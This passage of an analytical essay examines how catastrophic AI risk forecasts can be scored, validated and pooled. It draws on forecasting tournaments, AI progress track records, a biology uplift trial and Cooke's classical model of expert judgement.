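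Narayanan and Kapoor support the point about rarity with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each answer a different set of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each forecaster would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could tell from a track record that a forecaster habitually overestimates rare risks.

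### Checking the calculation

F and G differ only on the 1% of questions whose true probability is below G's floor, ε = 0.01. Averaged over all questions, G's expected disadvantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the log score and ε³/3, or about 0.00000033, under the Brier score. Luck moves the scores far more than that. From one question to the next, their variance is 0.25 under the log score and about 0.04 under the Brier score. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the expected gap has to be 1.645 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which gives

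N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / gap²

This comes to about 2 billion questions each under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor used 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ without the constants, so their log figure is about twenty times too low. Correcting this makes their argument slightly stronger, given its assumptions.

The assumption that matters is that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise comes from one of them happening to get harder questions than the other. Tournaments normally avoid this by giving everyone the same ones. F and G then score identically on the 99% of questions where they agree, and those scores cancel. Only the variance of the difference between their scores matters, and this is tiny: about 0.000025 under the log score and 0.0000000034 under the Brier score. The formula becomes

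N = 1.645² × variance of the difference / gap²

and the answer falls to about 110,000 questions under the log score and 80,000 under the Brier score.

Only about a thousand of those questions concern events with a probability below 1%, and the rest don't affect the comparison. An organiser who could identify these questions in advance could ask only them. About five of the thousand events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply about ten.

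Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 300 comparable, independent events, none of which then happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of that outcome would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance of each event were one in a million, the outcome would be about twenty times as likely. So a track record can reveal that someone overestimates rare risks, provided that enough comparable cases exist.

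Seismologists also have to compare forecasts of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares scoring rules on 2,000 to 20,000 bins, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event, and recommends checking beforehand whether the expected data could distinguish two forecasts. Organisers of an AI forecasting tournament could do the same check before anyone cites its winners as authorities on catastrophic risk.

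Extinction through AI has no comparable cases. Even for lesser disasters, 300 model releases would not be 300 comparable cases if the later models could do things the earlier ones could not. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can validate an extinction estimate from a track record, but they blame scoring rules too much. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when suitable scores exist.

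Scoring rules are a bigger part of the problem when forecasters assign a probability to every possible outcome, such as every possible death toll. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), proper scores cannot reliably distinguish between such forecasts based on the probabilities they give the most extreme outcomes. This result does not apply to forecasts of a single yes-or-no event.

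### Whether the log score rewards alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. They say the log score sets no limit on the penalty for missing a catastrophe, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should rationally report its higher end.

A forecaster might find 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible as the chance of a disaster. Any proper scoring rule gives that forecaster the best expected score for reporting the mean, 3.7%. Under the log score, reporting 10% instead would lower the expected score by 0.028 points, and reporting 0.1% would lower it by 0.098. Understating the risk is therefore worse than overstating it in this example, but 10% still scores worse on average than the mean.

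Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean, but reply that the median, here 1%, may be closer to what people intuitively think of as a true belief. But the mean, 3.7%, is the probability of the disaster that follows from this forecaster's own views, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. A regulator also needs it to calculate expected harm. However, nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% scenario, so the mean is unjustified if the forecaster has no good grounds for giving that scenario a one-in-three chance.

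Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose making the rules favour alarm, which some people want because underestimating an existential risk seems much worse than overestimating it. They would keep the forecasts honest and let policymakers decide afterwards how much extra weight to give to a missed catastrophe. Otherwise a regulator who received a high figure could not tell how much of it was belief and how much was caution, and might add a second margin for caution.

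A proper scoring rule can also stop being proper if people apply it only to selected cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that grading forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk of extremes. Journalists do something similar when they look, after a disaster, for the person who predicted it. Quiet periods instead favour forecasters who understate the risk. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, someone who always says 0% will outscore someone who correctly says 2% until one starts, and there is a two-in-three chance that none will start for twenty years.

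### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid the long wait for results. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide proven forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer. The organisers can then score a forecast for 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to look hard for the truth will do best by doing the same, but other outcomes are possible. In the paper's example, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by departing from any of these agreements alone. The first two agreements no longer hold if everyone knows that at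 least one participant always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and all of them expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 members of the public and ten questions on matters such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases later that month. They randomly assigned participants to be scored by the Brier rule, scored on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or not scored. On the main measure, where more negative means more accurate, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

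The result is encouraging for short-run questions. However, the reciprocal group had to match the answers of superforecasters who were competing for a prize for predicting the real outcomes, so both groups had an incentive to predict what would happen. When two teams predict each other's estimates of extinction, neither is rewarded for predicting the real outcome.

A second trial had the same limitation. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change American COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and the researchers judge that their recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies governments did not adopt.

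A forecaster may also give a false answer because she expects the other team to be biased. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that she would gain nothing by this if the other team were known to be well calibrated. But that reply assumes calibration, which nobody has been able to measure for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort makes forecasts more accurate when there is so little evidence to find.

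### Practising on small probabilities

Another approach is to make forecasters better at estimating small probabilities, which people can get badly wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed treats his ignorance as a reason to think an eruption fairly likely, and he says 5% because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

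Some evidence suggests that people can make fine distinctions between probabilities near zero. In research described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College and his co-authors found that forecasters gained the most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But Friedman's example was distinguishing 5% from 2%, which is very different from distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million.

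The tournaments that identified the superforecasters used questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely, so they did not test skill at judging rarer ones. The organisers chose this range deliberately, Tetlock and colleagues explain, since nobody can stand out on questions that everyone gets right. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. In 2022 they wrote that no one had tested superforecasting teams on extreme risks.

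Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed letting forecasters practise in simulated worlds, where an organiser can run thousands of cases and give feedback on probabilities below 1%. This would supply the missing cases only for the simulation, and they acknowledge a century of research showing that training in one subject rarely carries over to another. Even ordinary training has mixed results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared two groups of newcomers to a geopolitical tournament, 214 randomly assigned to probability training and 199 assigned to none. The trained group reasoned more in the way the course recommended, but its forecasts were not reliably more accurate.

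### Forecasting smaller events first

Forecasters can build a track record sooner by predicting precursors, which are smaller or earlier events that would make a catastrophe more likely. Tetlock and colleagues mention naval skirmishes in the South China Sea as possible warnings of a war between China and the United States. For AI, the precursors might be benchmark results, economic changes or minor accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting milestones like these, because they are neither unique nor especially rare. We also have reason to doubt someone's view of where AI is heading if its progress repeatedly surprises them.

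But milestones that are easy to score may not mean much. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought that passing the exams did not even show whether AI would replace workers.

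A good record on precursors also leaves the last step untested. The chance of a catastrophe that follows from some precursor is

P(precursor) × P(catastrophe, given the precursor)

A forecaster who is excellent at the first number may be hopeless at the second.

Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones has a similar weakness. The death tolls in a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a regular mathematical curve, which titotal extends to the whole human population. This gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten, and the extension adds another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and future systems may not resemble the ones that caused those deaths.

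### When expert safety judgements are valid

Safety engineers faced this problem long before it came up in AI. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several fields to find out when expert estimates of major accidents deserve more weight than anyone else's. They concluded that experts plausibly have an advantage only where the causes are local and they understand them well, as with a fire spreading through a building or a load on a bridge. The advantage shrinks when nobody is sure what belongs in the model, so it should be smaller for predicting how governments will respond to global warming than for predicting how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

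By that standard, an engineer's judgment about whether a filter will stop a familiar kind of attack deserves more trust than the same engineer's estimate of the probability that AI will escape human control. Whether AI escapes control depends on technology that nobody has built and on how governments and companies react.

Experience does not help much without feedback. Rae and Alexander point out that the failure rates demanded of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least strict level of a widely used international standard. The engineers who estimate these rates therefore never find out whether they were right. In these cases, Rae and Alexander argue, an expert's probability amounts to an endorsement of the design and the process behind it. People who are good at judging risk can be identified only by their past performance, and there is too little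 of it for rare disasters.

The evidence against the experts is also thin. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people, but none of the studies measured whether the risk estimates were accurate. Their case therefore shows only that the experts' advantage is unproven, not that it doesn't exist. They recommend that experts spend less effort quantifying risks and more describing them, including the causes, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence.

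Tetlock and colleagues defend probability estimates for extreme risks in a reply to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who had dismissed their forecasting tournaments as useless for such risks. They accept that they have not shown any skill at judging these risks, but argue that anyone who decides which dangers to prepare for is already making probability judgements, whether or not they write them down. If there were no way to dismiss far-fetched stories, they argue, campaigners could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, by imagining a bad enough disaster. They ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been readier to act if the briefers had a track record.

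## How well experts and forecasters have predicted AI so far

Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe have also predicted AI's test scores, its role in mathematics and how useful it would be to beginners in a laboratory. Many of those results are now known, and they show which way informed people tend to err about AI, though they cannot validate an estimate of extinction risk.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

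By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
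| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, as had forecasters in an earlier contest. *AI Forecasting* reports that when the contest's first benchmark questions resolved in 2022, the results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' predicted ranges.

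On each of the four XPT questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would tend to miss all four, so the evidence is probably little stronger than one or two independent questions would provide.

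The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

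Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. On short-run questions like these, a regulator could have done about as well as the panel by extending the trend in past data.

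The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of extinction through AI or the experts' higher one. This was a weak test, since it used only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, and could easily have missed a modest relationship.

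### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the standing LEAP panel estimated how soon AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

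In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI researchers' forecasts had been even further off than the panel's. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027.

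A single surprise counts in favour of some panellists over others, though it does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated. A quarter of the experts had given the result at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter had given it 10% or less, so the first group thought it at least five times as likely as the second did. Such disagreement was typical of LEAP. Across its early questions, Murphy and colleagues traced about half the total variation to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

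The panel's written reasons partly explain the miss. Cautious forecasters started from the rate of one solution in 25 years, which mathematicians had achieved without capable AI. They also argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems need new concepts. More confident forecasters cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Other panellists dismissed such statements as corporate talk, but this one proved right about the problem and roughly right about the date, though another company published first.

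Some forecasters may have given low answers because they were predicting when the prize would be awarded rather than when AI would solve the problem. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many cautious forecasters thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Someone who read the question that way could have expected an AI solution and still answered close to zero.

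### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd also compared a wider set of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but it had reached 94% by September.

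Todd attributes the early misses to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Todd compared forecasts with outcomes one by one and did not calculate proper scores. Many of the measures also rise together when AI improves, so a single surprise about the pace of progress can look like several.

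People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the answers of 421 people who took a survey about the year ahead:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
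| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical, since most came from a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A new OpenAI model also raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so some may have known about it when they answered. Still, their record shows that not all forecasters made the error. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

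More recently, AI has still progressed faster than forecasters expected. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

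### Biological risk and a laboratory trial

A regulator needs to know whether errors in predicting test scores also affect estimates of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports forecasts of both from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% assuming that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

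Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. By the panel's own reasoning, the relevant figure was therefore 1.5%, five times the headline estimate a regulator might have relied on. The experts also thought that safeguards could offset most of the added danger. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if developers also made their models harder to misuse and the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

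*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which written tests don't measure. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

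Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians, from which one can work out the predicted uplift:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
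| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to predicting the success rates, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. The ranking is less clear for uplift, the measure a regulator would want. The virologists predicted the smallest proportional gain from AI, while the superforecasters predicted the smallest gain in percentage points (8, against the virologists' 10). Because there were only 17 virologists, the differences in either comparison could be due to chance.

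The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% would succeed with AI, which would have meant about 21 people rather than four. It does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because only nine people finished and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

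Other measures of AI's help to beginners gave different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, although the median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI examined had given this only a 30% chance. OpenAI sets that rating itself, and it applied the higher one to newer models than those in the trial. Within about a year, forecasters underestimated AI's help to beginners by one measure and overestimated it by another.

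The trial's results changed forecasters' opinions about harm only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among those who had best predicted the trial, it started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, and the median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to slightly more than double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also requires somebody with the motive and means to cause one.

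The initial 0.3% is surprisingly low, because the second panel gave it after o3 had matched the virologists, and the first panel had put the risk at 1.5% if that happened. The second panel also used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, which included events causing $1 trillion in damage and so should, if anything, have raised its estimate. The two panels had different members, and the second may have thought the test less important. Whatever the reason, the first panel's conditional estimate did not predict what similar experts would say once the condition was met. This is a reason for caution about rules that tighten automatically when AI passes a test.

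### How much faster AI makes programmers

Programmers have overestimated how much AI helps them in their work. This matters for risk because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to develop safeguards. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on the real tasks of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

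In a February follow-up to the study that found a slowdown, METR (2026) estimated that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thinks the time saved could be much larger among the programmers and on the tasks missing from the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, the programmers who gain most from it have less reason to join a study that sometimes requires them to work without it.

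METR (2026) turned to a survey in May, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. In July, METR (2026) used an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic to estimate how much more productive its researchers had become, with the formula

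U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain, g is the speed-up on coding, β is the weight of coding in a researcher's work, and σ is how easily coding can replace other tasks. In the simplest case, where σ approaches 1, U reduces to g^β, and g equals the rise in code output. Eight times the code would then make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive if β were 0.5, but only about 1.9 times if β were 0.3. The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about β, even though code output is fairly easy to measure.

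### From errors about capability to estimates of harm

Most of the errors about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue were underestimates, while those about laboratory success and programmers' speed were overestimates. People who underestimated AI did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because the chance of harm once AI has an ability is a separate judgement, and they may have overestimated that chance.

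Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will soon be able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. She puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 2% if it can and 0.1% if it cannot. Her overall estimate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%

AI then gains the ability, so by her own figures the risk is now 2%. But if other obstacles would stop nearly all attackers, the ability might add almost nothing and the true risk might still be 0.1%. Her original estimate would then have been nearly three times the true risk, even though she underestimated AI progress.

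The same reasoning counts against taking comfort from the laboratory trial. It tested models from mid-2025, and forecasters who had seen its results expected slightly more beginners to succeed with later models (7% in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030). The trial also did not measure how many people would try to cause an outbreak, or the harm by experts who need little help.

Faster progress should affect risk estimates for the next few years more than those that run to 2100. Even the sceptics in the 2023 exercise expected very capable AI by 2100, and their low estimates depended on what would happen afterwards. In the near term, an ability that arrives early leaves less time to build defences. If a panel predicted that a dangerous ability would arrive five years later than it did, the panel probably also overestimated how long governments had to prepare.

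## Combining experts who disagree and showing what they do not know

A regulator who consults several panels may need to combine their probabilities into one. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.38%, the AI experts in the same tournament put it at 3%, and the concerned group of 2023 put it at 25%, although the first two figures cover only extinction and the third covers a wider range of disasters. Combining the three estimates gives between 3% and 9.5%, depending on the rule used.

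### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by three, which gives 9.5%. The median is the middle estimate, 3%. The third common rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.0038/0.9962 × 0.03/0.97 × 0.25/0.75)^(1/3) = 0.034

Odds of 0.034 correspond to a probability of 3.3%. This rule is the geometric mean of odds, also known as logarithmic pooling. Here it gives nearly the same answer as the median, but the rules behave very differently when one expert changes an estimate:

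| | Original estimates | Lowest falls to 0.0038% | Highest rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 9.3% | 17.8% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

An expert who cuts a risk estimate a hundredfold may have found strong evidence of safety. The cut barely changes the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates, but it lowers the geometric mean of their odds by more than three-quarters.

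The arithmetic mean suits a regulator who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule with the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is their average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every estimate contains some evidence. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the regulator pools their estimates, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose all three experts accept that a finding is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of odds rises to 9.3% either way. The arithmetic mean comes to 19.9% if the experts update first and 23.9% if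 the regulator pools first. These two figures would match only if the regulator also gave more weight to the experts who most expected the finding.

However, a single expert who says zero forces the geometric mean of odds to zero. The result can also depend on how the organisers divide up the question. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe through misuse and a 9% chance of one through loss of control, while another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the total at 10%. If the analyst takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and neither) and rescales the results to total 100%, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 6.25%, which neither expert believes. The arithmetic mean gives 10% whether or not the question is divided.

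The median protects against a typing error or a single extreme answer, but when a panel is split into two camps, changing one member can move it a long way. If eleven members say 0.1% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.1%. Replacing one of the eleven with someone who says 20% moves the median to 20%.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters had answered, and the geometric mean of odds performed better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. This result is weak guidance for catastrophes, because the rules differ mainly on very small probabilities, where there are few outcomes to test them against. They nearly agree on middling probabilities. For 20%, 30% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds gives 29.3%.

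### What one figure hides

Three experts who all say 3% have the same median as three who say 0.38%, 3% and 25%, but a regulator should have much more confidence in the first median if those experts reached their views independently. The second set's average of 9.5% also doesn't show that almost nine-tenths of it comes from the concerned group's estimate of 25%.

Equal weighting is not neutral either. The three estimates came from 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts and 11 concerned participants. Weighting the groups equally produces the 9.5%, but weighting them by size would reduce it to 3.1%.

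Pooling ranges can be even more misleading. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which looks as precise as either expert's answer, though both experts think the quantity is unlikely to lie there. The paper recommends averaging the whole probability distributions, which keeps the disagreement visible.

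### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can test experts and weight them by their results instead of weighting them all equally. Roger Cooke developed a procedure for this, now known as the classical model, in the Netherlands in the 1980s. Each expert answers the client's questions and some test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For one test question in an American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct answer was 200.

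For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, measures how far the results depart from this pattern. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give it as

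calibration score = 1 − F(2n × Σ s ln(s/p))

Here n is the number of test questions, p is the expected share of answers in each of the four intervals, s is the actual share, and F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

An expert could score well by always giving enormous ranges, so the model also measures informativeness:

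informativeness = Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the whole plausible scale that falls in each interval. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles the score. The expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average informativeness score across the questions. The model usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, which the analyst chooses to make the combined forecast perform as well as possible.

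Two invented experts who answer ten test questions show how this works:

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Typical low, middle and high values on a scale of 0 to 100 | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |

The bold expert is twice as informative but gets less than 1% of the weight, because six of the ten answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have. Narrow ranges increase an expert's weight mainly when the expert is already reasonably well calibrated. With so few questions, the chi-squared formula is approximate, and Nane and Cooke consider it good enough only for detecting large differences.

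Nane and Cooke also explain why they don't just use the Brier score. In their example, two forecasters each divide 1,000 days evenly among ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is badly calibrated, since it rains on only 1% of the days she gives a 45% chance of rain and on 99% of the days she gives 55%. Her Brier score is still nearly twice as good, because she separates wet days from dry ones so well. A regulator who compared her 45% with a legal limit would be badly misled.

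### Whether the weights work on new questions

Experts are often overconfident even in their own fields. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006 had calibration scores below 5%. Most panels still included one or two experts who scored at least 5%.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the answers to the client's questions, because the true values rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions, graded the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them.

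These 42 victories were scored by multiplying calibration by informativeness. On new questions, the weighted forecasts won because their ranges were narrower. They were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted forecasts, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54, although 0.43 is still close to the 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. A regulator who mainly fears overconfidence would therefore gain less from the weights than the number of victories suggests.

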